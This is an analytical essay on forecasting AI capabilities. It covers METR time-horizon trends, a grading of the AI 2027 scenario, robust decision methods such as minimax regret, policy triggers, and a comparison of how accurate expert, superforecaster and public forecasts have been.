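In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about one hour. A forecaster who wanted the figure for November 2026, twenty months later, only had to choose a doubling time. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days over the whole record, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives four months for METR's original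 chart.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | the whole record | 7 hours |
| 6.1 months | 2024 | 10 hours |
| 4.4 months | 2025 up to August | 23 hours |
| 4 months | Newsroom America's figure | 32 hours |

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The four-month trend was therefore far closer to the reported horizon than the seven-month one, though the comparison is rough because the tasks changed. If the human times were 2.3 times too long for the new tasks but right for the old ones, the horizon would be about 12 hours, which is closer to the seven-month forecast. If 27 hours is right, the doubling time averaged 4.2 months over the twenty months, so a recent figure of 3.6 would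 fit a trend that was still speeding up.

In March 2025, though, there were good arguments for both trends. The seven-month trend was based on six years of models, and the strong results from a few recent ones might have been due to chance. The four-month trend was based on fewer models, but developers had built them with newer methods, and older models might have been a poor guide to how fast those methods would improve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls that it was unclear whether the faster trend would continue. His forecasts often fell halfway between the two trends, and many were too slow.

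The midpoint between 7 and 32 hours on a logarithmic scale is 15 hours, which neither trend predicts. It would be better to keep both trends and give each a probability. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether models will pass 16 hours by November 2026. Under the slow trend they will not, and under the fast trend they will, so if we ignore the scatter around each line, the forecast is the probability that the fast trend is right. Two forecasters with the same measurements could therefore give forecasts of 30% and 70% because they disagree about how likely the fast trend is. The trend was supposed to replace judgement, but forecasters still need judgement to decide how much weight to give each trend.

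### Extrapolating test scores

Many capability forecasts are about the score on a fixed test. A straight line through the scores eventually rises above 100%, the highest score possible. Scores also tend to rise slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top, so a line through the early scores will usually be too flat to match the faster rise that follows.

It is better to draw the line through the log-odds of the score because, under METR's formula, steady doubling of the time horizon implies a straight line in log-odds as long as β stays the same. If the horizon doubles every d months, α/β rises by 1 every d months, so the log-odds of success on tasks of any fixed length rise by β/d each month.

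On the log-odds scale, going from 2% to 4% is a gain of 0.71 and going from 10% to 20% is a gain of 0.81, but going from 10% to 12% is a gain of only 0.20. Todd says his failure to appreciate this was another reason his early forecasts were too low.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* provides some figures to practise on. Between March and October 2026, the success rate of the company's AI agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. Extending each pair of figures in seven-month steps gives:

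| Date | 2–4 hours, straight line | 2–4 hours, log-odds | 4–8 hours, straight line | 4–8 hours, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 (measured) | 46% | 46% | 35% | 35% |
| May 2027 | 69% | 71% | 57% | 66% |
| December 2027 | 92% | 87% | 79% | 87% |
| July 2028 | 115% | 95% | 101% | 96% |

The log-odds forecasts stay below 100%, but by July 2028 they show the agents doing slightly better on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which is hard to believe. Two measurements are too few to estimate a slope reliably. One remedy is to assume that log-odds rise at the same rate for tasks of every length. Nguyen and Fithian's models impose a similar restriction by using one β for all AI systems, and such models predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's original method did.

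A forecaster who changes the scale still has to choose where the trend starts. The best score on FrontierMath was 40.7% at the end of 2025. Anyone extrapolating that year's progress to September 2026 had to decide whether the year began at 2% or at 24%, the score after o3. The log-odds line reaches 91% if it starts at 2%, but only 55% if it starts at 24%. The actual score was 94%, according to Todd.

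### Grading AI 2027

Forecasters can also combine many trends into one account of the future. The best-known example is AI 2027, a detailed scenario that a small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over all coding and then become superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened. They gave each measurable quantity a pace multiplier, which is 1 if progress matches the scenario's pace and 0.5 if it is half as fast.

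OpenAI's market value, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario appeared. The scenario predicted that the leading company would reach $500 billion in June 2025, about two months later. OpenAI reached it in October, after about six months, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace. But its revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion.

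Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging by category gave figures from 58% to 66%. Averaging over individual predictions, which they considered a worse guide, gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In July 2026 they added that a preliminary analysis of newer data pointed to about 75%. The scenario appeared 33 months before the end of 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, those 33 months of progress would take 51 months, moving the scenario's end to mid-2029. At 75%, they would take 44 months, moving it to December 2028.

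The forecasters' grade for their time-horizon forecast depended on which of their curves they used. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path in their April 2025 model, which would make the forecast almost exactly right. But it was growing at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error, and by that comparison the forecast was much too fast.

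By the time of the grading, the group had replaced the April 2025 model with the AI Futures Model, which allows for slower growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers, and for AI's contribution to AI research. At a 65% pace, the new model put the path from automated coding to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030, somewhat later than simple stretching did. Lifland and Kokotajlo had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. By November, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) had quoted Kokotajlo as saying the intelligence explosion now seemed likely to come in 2027 "after all".

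### From assumptions to a distribution

A structured model such as the AI Futures Model produces a distribution of dates. Its users state how likely they think different values of each input are. A computer then draws a value for every input, calculates the date those values imply, and repeats this thousands of times. The model's probability of reaching a capability by a given year is the share of runs that reach it by then.

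A much simpler version has only two uncertain inputs. Suppose AI can automate coding once its time horizon reaches either a working month (167 hours) or a working year (2,000 hours). Suppose also that the horizon is 27 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 or every 7 months.

| Doubling time | Horizon needed | Arrival | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | working month | September 2027 | 35% |
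| 7 months | working month | June 2028 | 15% |
| 3.6 months | working year | October 2028 | 35% |
| 7 months | working year | July 2030 | 15% |

If the faster doubling time has a 70% chance, each required horizon has a 50% chance, and doubling time and horizon are independent, the chance of automated coding is 35% by the end of 2027 and 85% by the end of 2028. Lowering the chance of the faster doubling time to 40% reduces these figures to 20% and 70%.

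The table leaves out feedback from AI to AI research. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the working-year horizon arrives after about 17 months instead of 22. The doubling times then add up to at most 36 months, so the model predicts that AI will reach any horizon, however long, within three years. That prediction follows from the assumed 10% reduction. METR's data up to March 2025 favoured a constant doubling time over a curve that shoots up in this way, but they could hardly rule out feedback that began later.

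Writing a model down lets people who disagree see which input they disagree about. But a distribution built from guessed inputs can look more scientific than it is. Sarma and colleagues want independent groups to challenge the core assumptions of the most influential models, show how the results change with the inputs, and compare the predictions with what happens. METR (2026) mentions a step in this direction, a simplified version of the AI Futures Model by one of its researchers.

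*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* disputes the extrapolation from METR's tasks to real work. It finds that, at an 80% success rate, AI could do jobs of about 16 minutes for OpenAI's staff and 9 minutes for Google's. Extrapolations of METR's chart gave lengths 33 and 41 times greater, and AI 2027's original path was too high by a factor of more than 100. A constant gap of 33 times would only delay the forecast capabilities by about five doublings, or 18 months at the current rate. But the essay argues that the gap is growing, in which case METR's doubling time is also too short for real work.

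Some of the gap arises because METR measures how long tasks take contractors who are new to each project. The essay cites an estimate that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. The gap also depends on the success rate used for the comparison. A log-odds line through OpenAI's October figures reaches 50% at a little over two hours, about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. At that success rate, the contractors' slower work might explain most of the difference.

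### Saturation, hindsight and broken trends

Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, after which they can't show further progress. METR can keep adding longer tasks, but its trend then depends on whether an hour of work means the same on the new tasks as on the old ones. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that it will. In January, METR ran the same models on both sets of tasks, which at least shows how much the change of tasks affects the results.

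A critic could also say that the time horizon became famous because it happened to give a straight line. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has a vertical axis on which each extra unit means the same improvement, so whether progress looks steady or explosive depends on the units. People raised similar doubts when OpenAI proposed tracking how well its models predict unseen text. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which values, and Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the graph was an artefact of measurement.

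The time horizon can reasonably be defended against the charge of hindsight, because METR published its line in March 2025 and later models kept improving exponentially, even if the original slope was too low. Lewis's objection matters much more to anyone who treats the line as a measure of general intelligence than to a laboratory that only wants to know when models will manage a particular kind of task. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, but these were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that no model had passed 30% on the messiest half of METR's original tasks. Newsroom America reports that, in the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff judged none of them useful. The trend is therefore better evidence about when AI will be able to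 break into a computer network, where success is easy to check, than about when it will choose good research projects.

Even a well-measured trend can break, and AI may have begun to break the trend in its own capabilities by speeding up AI research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's index of model capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the growth of a time horizon that had been doubling every seven months sped up by that much, the horizon would grow almost tenfold in a year (between 6-fold and 28-fold across the interval) instead of a little over threefold.

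METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI's help, though it was very unsure of that number. It also warned that the earlier years may have been unusually slow and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. Outsiders can't examine much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

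Human forecasters didn't see the change coming either. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. A trend line at least makes a break visible, because new results land above it. A laboratory can then give more weight to the faster trend or tie a safeguard directly to the measured horizon. Either response depends on measuring new models often. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a laboratory that measured only once a year could find that the horizon had grown tenfold between measurements.

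## The view that plans should not rest on one probability

Two forecasters who gave different weights to the faster trend could put the chance of automated coding by the end of 2027 at 20% and 35%. A government could wait for them to agree, or look for a plan that works tolerably well whoever is right.

People who hold this view see AI as a case of deep uncertainty. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of long-term policy (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), uses the term when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the main forces interact, how likely different futures are, or how to value the outcomes. A plan designed around a best guess may then fail badly. For example, a government that prepares only for a dangerous capability arriving in 2045 would be in serious trouble if it arrived in 2028.

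### From a few stories to thousands

Scenario planning is a simple way to test a plan against several futures. A group writes a handful of stories about what might happen and discusses how its plans would fare in each. Lempert and colleagues mention a set of scenarios about the end of apartheid in South Africa. In "Ostrich" the government tried to carry on as before, and in "Icarus" a new majority government took power on promises it could not keep. People with very different expectations could use these names to argue about the same choices. A planner could likewise test her plan against AI 2027 without deciding how likely that scenario is.

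But a handful of stories leaves out most of what could happen, and people are drawn to stories about one dramatic event rather than slow change. Scenario planning also offers no systematic way to compare policies. Lempert and colleagues therefore propose robust decision making, in which a computer generates hundreds to millions of scenarios, each combining one strategy with one possible future. The planner looks for a robust strategy, one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures and by the standards of people with different values. She then uses the computer to search for futures in which that strategy fails, and either changes the strategy or knowingly accepts the risk.

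We can do a small version of this by hand. The model of automated coding had four futures, with arrival in September 2027, June 2028, October 2028 or July 2030. Suppose a laboratory wants a safeguard that takes 18 months to build to be in place before automated coding arrives. If the laboratory starts in November 2026, it finishes in time in three of the four futures. If it starts a year later, it finishes in time in only one. The earlier start fails only if automated coding arrives in September 2027, so the laboratory might add a cruder safeguard that takes nine months. It can work out this much without deciding how likely the faster trend is.

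When Lempert and colleagues applied their method to economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century, they found that no fixed strategy was robust. They settled on a strategy called Safety Valve, which could change as new information came in. In *Shaping the Future*, Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) describe a safety valve for climate policy that ensures that emissions fall but limits the cost.

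### Maxmin and minimax regret

"Reasonably well" leaves a lot to the planner's judgement. Decision theorists have developed more exact rules, including maxmin expected utility, which a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg can help explain. One urn holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Another holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. A person wins $100 for correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. People tend not to mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer betting on the first urn. No single probability explains this. If they thought black was less than 50% likely in the second urn, they would have to think red was more than 50% likely, so they should prefer betting on red there to betting on the first urn.

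Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, suggest that the person knows too little about the second urn to settle on one prior, so she considers a set of them, C. She values each option f by its expected utility under the least favourable prior in the set,

V(f) = min E_P[u(f)], taken over every P in C,

and chooses the option with the highest value. Suppose she thinks the chance of black in the second urn could be anything from 40% to 60%. If utility is proportional to money, a bet on either colour is worth $40 to her, while a bet on the first urn is worth $50.

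Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that people follow this rule if and only if their preferences meet a short list of conditions. One of these, uncertainty aversion, requires a mixture of two equally good options to be at least as good as either. For example, if the person lets a fair coin choose her colour, she has a 50% chance of winning, regardless of what the second urn contains. She therefore prefers the coin to choosing a colour herself, whereas someone with a single prior who considered the colours equally good would gain nothing from using the coin.

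Minimax regret, which Savage proposed, needs no probabilities. The regret of a plan in a given future is

regret = loss from the plan − smallest loss from any available plan in that future.

The planner finds each plan's greatest regret across all the futures and chooses the plan whose greatest regret is smallest. Lempert and colleagues use regret to search for robust strategies, but they let decision-makers judge which futures should count for more.

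Maxmin and minimax regret can lead to very different uses of evidence. Che and colleagues reject maxmin for a decision-maker who doesn't know how good her data are, because she would plan for the worst case, in which the data are pure noise, and so ignore them. Minimax regret also takes into account what she would lose by ignoring data that turned out to be informative, which gives her a reason to learn from them.

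### Preparing now, waiting or doing some of each

Suppose a government is deciding when to prepare for a dangerous AI capability that may arrive early (before 2030) or late. It can prepare fully now, wait, or follow a staged plan, in which it trains a small team now and completes its preparations when it sees warning signs. The table gives invented losses in millions of dollars, including the cost of preparing.

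| Plan | Loss if early | Loss if late | Regret if early | Regret if late | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Staged plan | 35 | 8 | 15 | 8 | 15 |

Minimax regret picks the staged plan, although it is not the best plan in either future. If the government considers every probability possible, maxmin picks preparing now, because its worst loss is 20 and the staged plan's is 35. If the government can narrow the chance of early arrival to between 10% and 40%, the staged plan's worst expected loss falls to 18.8, and maxmin also picks that plan.

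An ordinary calculation of expected loss often gives the same answer. If early arrival has probability p, the expected losses are 20 for preparing, 100p for waiting and 8 + 27p for the staged plan. The staged plan beats waiting when p is above 8/73, or about 0.11, and beats preparing when p is below 12/27, or about 0.44. As with the laboratory's safeguard, a forecast matters only if it moves the government's estimate of p across one of those limits.

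The staged plan is also a fairly cheap compromise for many people outside the limits:

| Chance of early arrival | Prepare now | Wait | Staged plan | Extra loss from the staged plan over the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 5 | 9.4 | 4.4 |
| 8% | 20 | 8 | 10.2 | 2.2 |
| 20% | 20 | 20 | 13.4 | 0 |
| 40% | 20 | 40 | 18.8 | 0 |
| 60% | 20 | 60 | 24.2 | 4.2 |
| 90% | 20 | 90 | 32.3 | 12.3 |

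An official who puts the probability of early arrival at 8% would rather wait, and one who puts it at 60% would rather prepare, but each expects to lose less than $5 million by accepting the staged plan instead. They may find it easier to accept that plan than to persuade each other. The compromise is much more expensive for someone who is 90% sure of early arrival.

### RAND's advice on AGI

Sarma and colleagues apply this kind of thinking to AGI. Language models drafted most of their report, and the researchers had to correct wrong dates, misattributed quotations and references to papers that did not exist. The researchers checked every reference, but the report's facts are still worth checking at their sources. For example, the summary gives 2047 as the median date for human-level AI in the most recent large survey as of early 2026, but a footnote dates the survey's medians to 2023, so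 the figure is a poor guide to what experts thought in 2026.

The main recommendations depend little on such figures. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, the way defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They also want forecasters to say how the outlook would change under different policies. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a particular action would make it less likely.

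Preparing too late can also do more harm than preparing too early. If powerful AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, governments that prepared in the 2020s will have spent money early, though much of what they paid for, such as technical staff and ways of testing AI systems, would still be useful. But Sarma and colleagues warn against using this asymmetry to justify unlimited precaution. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions lost as a result.

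Overlooking such costs could change the government's choice. If officials put the cost of preparing now at 10 instead of 20, the greatest regret from preparing now falls to 10 and the greatest regret from the staged plan rises to 25. Using minimax regret, they would then prepare now, although they would choose the staged plan if they counted the full cost.

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on when AGI arrives. They think governments should build expertise, test AI systems and track their capabilities no matter when they expect AGI. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if AGI may come soon, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs assumes that it will take longer. They would base security measures on what AI systems are shown to do before release, and help for workers on observed changes in jobs and wages. Governments would still need to set up retraining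 and unemployment schemes in advance, because these take years to arrange.

Policies that depend on AI timelines need triggers, meaning observations that would lead officials to reconsider them. Sarma and colleagues suggest two that would cast doubt on longer timelines: AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Forecasters can help officials choose what to watch and decide when to revisit a policy, even if nobody trusts the forecasters' date for AGI.

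### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian, who expresses uncertainty as a single set of probabilities and updates it on evidence, would object that the government has used probabilities without admitting it. The staged plan minimises expected loss only if early arrival is between 11% and 44% likely, so a government that chooses it is acting as if the probability is in that range.

Planners also rely on probabilities when they decide which futures are plausible. Suppose an adviser wants to add sudden arrival to the list of futures, with a loss of 100 for preparing now, 300 for waiting and 180 for the staged plan. The staged plan's regret in that future is 80, so the minimax regret choice changes to preparing now, whether the adviser thinks sudden arrival has a 10% chance or a one-in-a-million chance. Someone who minimises expected loss and gives early arrival a 25% chance if there is no sudden arrival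 would switch only if sudden arrival were more than about 6% likely. The decision to list sudden arrival therefore depends partly on its probability.

Lempert and colleagues count a future as plausible if no available information refutes it, and they would rather include some impossible futures than leave out an important one. This is sensible when searching for weaknesses in a plan, but dangerous if the worst future on the list then determines which plan is chosen. They acknowledge that Savage himself thought minimax regret could be too sensitive to unlikely disasters and could give one person's view as much weight as a view that a hundred people share.

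Regret also depends on which plans are on the list. Suppose an official proposes a crash programme that would lose 5 if the capability came early and 60 if it came late. The smallest possible loss from early arrival falls from 20 to 5, so the staged plan's greatest regret doubles from 15 to 30. Preparing now still has a greatest regret of 20, so it becomes the choice. Nobody would pick the crash programme, which has a greatest regret of 60. An official who wanted to prepare now could therefore get her way by proposing a plan she expected everyone to reject. This trick wouldn't work on someone minimising expected loss with fixed probabilities or using maxmin with a fixed set of priors.

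Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats this dependence on the list of options as a way to identify ambiguity from people's choices. On that reading, the government's choice changes with the list because the government has no firm probability to rely on. That may explain the behaviour, but it doesn't protect the government from the official. It would help to check whether the choice stays the same when a few options are added or removed.

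A defender of robust planning can also accept that the staged plan implies a range of probabilities. People can agree much more easily that early arrival is between 11% and 44% likely than that it is 23% likely. Lempert and colleagues allow probabilities late in an analysis, once planners have narrowed the uncertainties to a few, and ask how much those probabilities would have to change to alter the conclusion. A careful Bayesian would ask the same thing, so the two methods differ little in an example with two futures. They differ more when there are dozens of related uncertainties, because few people could state sensible probabilities for all their combinations.

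Robust planning also helps people find options. If the government compared only preparing and waiting, and early arrival had a 20% chance, it would expect to lose $20 million either way. A more precise forecast would help it choose between them, but looking for the weaknesses in both might lead it to the staged plan, which has an expected loss of $13.4 million.

Using a set of probabilities can make it harder to learn, though. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, point out that people who update every probability in a set separately do not always learn properly. For example, if a planner's set runs from 1% to 99% and she sees a warning sign that is ten times as likely if the capability is coming early as if it is not, her new set runs from about 9% to 99.9%, which is still nearly useless. Halpern and Leung propose giving the members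 of the set different weights, so that she can rely less on the probabilities that fit the evidence badly. A Bayesian might well say that she now has probabilities over probabilities.

The hardest problem for both sides is a future that nobody has thought of. Hansen and Sargent's *Risk ambiguity and misspecification* brings ideas from engineering into decision theory to deal with wrong models. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* notes that Bayesian reasoning works perfectly only for someone with unlimited computing power and the correct hypothesis among those she considers. It suggests that AI forecasters often lack the correct hypothesis, and gives the rise of large language models as an example of something observers failed to predict. But it warns that scenario planning could be even worse. Planners may assume that they know roughly how events will unfold, and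 while forecasters find out when their probabilities keep turning out badly, planners have no way to notice that all their scenarios are poor.

### Triggers that fire too late

The staged plan loses only 35 after an early arrival because we assumed that the government sees the warning signs in time. Suppose the plan loses 100 if the government misses them, the same as waiting would. If early arrival is 25% likely, the staged plan then beats preparing now only if the government has at least a 68% chance of reacting in time. Under minimax regret, the government would reject the staged plan if a missed warning were on the list of futures, because the plan's greatest regret would be 80.

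Whether a trigger comes in time depends on the speed of progress. Suppose a government needs three months to get new measurements, three to decide and twelve to finish its preparations. The trigger must then come 18 months before the danger. If progress follows METR's time horizons, the government must set the trigger five doublings early at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, or about two and a half doublings early if the doubling time is seven months.

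| Doubling time | Latest trigger if danger begins at a working month (167 hours) | Latest trigger if danger begins at a working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 5 hours | 63 hours |
| 7 months | 28 hours | 337 hours |

If the government sets the trigger at 337 hours because it expects slow progress, but the doubling time is really 3.6 months, it will have only about nine months left, and even less if the doubling time is shrinking. The government therefore needs a forecast of how fast AI will progress to set the trigger safely, even though it adopted the staged plan partly to avoid relying on forecasts.

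We can check Sarma and colleagues' trigger, software projects lasting several weeks, in the same way by counting two working weeks as 80 hours. At the faster rate, AI's horizon would grow from 27 hours in November 2026 to 80 hours in about May 2027. It would reach a working month less than four months after that, and a working year 17 months after the trigger. The government's preparations would be almost on time for the working-year horizon but more than a year late for the working-month one.

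People also have to be able to measure the trigger before the harm occurs. *Hurdles of using forecasting* observes that some of the most important questions, such as whether AI will permanently disempower humanity, can be answered only once it is too late to act. Officials therefore have to use substitutes such as time horizons, which can also be hard to measure. In May 2026 METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so officials would have struggled to tell that month whether a model had passed a trigger set at 80 hours.

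Interpreting the evidence cautiously can add to the delay. Che and colleagues' decision-maker, who guards against the possibility that her data are poor, eventually learns the truth if the data are informative, but with large samples she always treats the evidence as weaker than it is. To reduce her error from 1% to 0.01%, she needs roughly four times as much data, while someone who knows how good the data are needs about twice as much. This caution is a drawback when each new measurement takes months and the capability keeps growing in the meantime.

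Sarma and colleagues advise against an automatic trigger, even though it would save the three months of deciding. AI systems have passed professional exams and many other milestones without any dramatic change in policy. People find it hard to say in advance which milestones will matter, and they argue about each one when it arrives. Sarma and colleagues would therefore use triggers to prompt a review without committing anyone to a particular response. The review could become a way to put off the decision, since Lempert and colleagues note that people sometimes pretend to be adaptive to delay hard choices. A government could commit in advance to cheap, reversible steps, such as hiring evaluators, and leave only the expensive ones to a review.

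If the danger begins at a horizon of one working month and the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, the right trigger was a horizon of about five hours. The best public models passed that level well before November 2026, so the staged plan would call for no more waiting, and the government should already be preparing.

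## Whose forecasts of AI capability have been closest

A government that waits for warning signs still needs someone's estimate of how fast AI is advancing. Since 2022, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public have all made forecasts about AI that can now be checked against results. Most of them underestimated progress on tests of AI ability. In the large panels, specialists usually came closer than superforecasters, and both came closer than the public, but the differences between the groups were often smaller than the error every group made.

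### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to four results in AI:

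| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we treat these as yes-or-no forecasts, the specialists' average Brier penalty is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Answering 50% every time would have given 0.25. If the four results were independent, the specialists' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000. But the results were hardly independent, since better language models raised scores on all of these tests at once. Both groups may have made one large mistake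 about language models rather than four separate ones.

Over all 38 questions, the specialists' lead disappeared. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The forecasts about climate technology help explain this. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $3.50 from specialists and $4.50 from superforecasters. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.60 million from specialists and 0.32 million from superforecasters. In both AI and climate, the specialists expected more from the technology they knew best than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

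Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". These rules were hard to beat because many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. On the AI questions, however, "no change" would have done terribly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. There was weak evidence that the median beat "no change", but none that it beat "the trend continues". A decision-maker in 2022 would therefore have gained more from taking the median of many people's forecasts than from choosing which group to ask.

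### What the better Olympiad forecast was worth

On the Olympiad question, the specialists' forecast of 8.6% scored better than the superforecasters' 2.3%, by about 0.12 on the Brier penalty (0.835 against 0.955) and about 1.3 on the log score (−2.45 against −3.77). If no AI system had reached the gold standard, the specialists' forecast would have scored worse by only 0.007 on the Brier penalty and 0.07 on the log score. Their forecast had the better expected Brier score if the true probability was above about 5.5%, the midpoint of the two forecasts, but one result isn't enough to tell whether it was.

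Suppose the organisers of online mathematics contests could have paid in advance for a way to stop contestants from cheating with AI. If it cost 5% of the damage it prevented, an organiser would have bought it on the 8.6% forecast but not on the 2.3% forecast, and buying it would have saved her 95% of the damage. At a price of 1% of the damage, she would have bought it on either forecast, and at 20% on neither. If the price varied evenly across organisers from 0 to 100% of the damage, only about 6% of them would have decided differently on the two forecasts. The average gain across all organisers from using the higher forecast would have been 0.06 of the damage, which is half the improvement in the Brier score.

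The difference between the two forecasts matters to people who guard against unlikely events, even though both forecasts could be called "very unlikely". Many decisions about dangerous capabilities involve guarding against such events.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The AGI forecasts with a median of 2050 came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has answered monthly surveys since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first three surveys drew answers from 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions. Each survey has five or six questions with detailed rules for deciding the answers. The organisers pay experts $2,000 for a full year and award prizes for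 accuracy, using proper scoring rules.

People who accept such an invitation may differ from those who decline it. Among the respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk, compared with 14% of the people in the original sample. The results barely changed when the organisers corrected for this by giving respondents with these ties less weight.

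For quantities such as test scores, panelists state three quantiles, as Cooke's experts do, but at 25%, 50% and 75%. One standard rule for scoring a number x that should have a probability τ below it is

penalty = τ(y − x) if the result y is above x, and (1 − τ)(x − y) if it is below.

The rule penalizes a forecast that turns out too low more heavily when the forecaster was supposed to be confident that the result would fall below it. We can apply it to the panel's first forecast of the best score on FrontierMath, made in the summer of 2025. At that time, the best model scored 19% in Epoch AI's own tests, and at the end of the year the best score was 40.7%.

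| Forecast for the end of 2025 | 25% chance of being below | 50% chance of being below | 75% chance of being below | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 23.3% | 31% | 41.3% | 9.4 |
| Public | 20% | 27% | 35% | 16.3 |
| "No change" | 19% | 19% | 19% | 32.6 |

The rows for the experts and the public use the median answer to each question. The experts did much better than a forecast of "no change", and the result fell just inside the middle half of their typical range. Superforecasters gave similar forecasts. But at least three-quarters of the experts erred in the same direction, with a middle estimate below the final score.

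Their longer forecasts have done worse. For the end of 2030, the typical expert gave a median forecast of 75% and only a 25% chance of a score above 93%. Todd reports a score of 94% for September 2026. Some of the rise may come from corrections to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes an update in June 2026 that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. If some of those errors had made the marking program reject correct answers, the update would have raised scores without any improvement in the models.

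In the panelists' written reasons, one low forecaster thought the fastest progress was over and scores were close to leveling off. A mathematician on the panel doubted that language models could ever do advanced mathematics, arguing that it requires a kind of creativity that doesn't come from patterns in language. High forecasters pointed to earlier tests such as MATH, where scores had risen from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023. In this case, the history of other tests was a better guide than arguments about the limits of language models.

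AI models passed the panel's coding forecasts even sooner. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. According to a reader's comment on the post, GPT-5.2 solved five of only 15 problems. Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight of the 15. By either figure, a model reached the experts' 2030 forecast about five years early, though the comparison is noisy because the test is so small.

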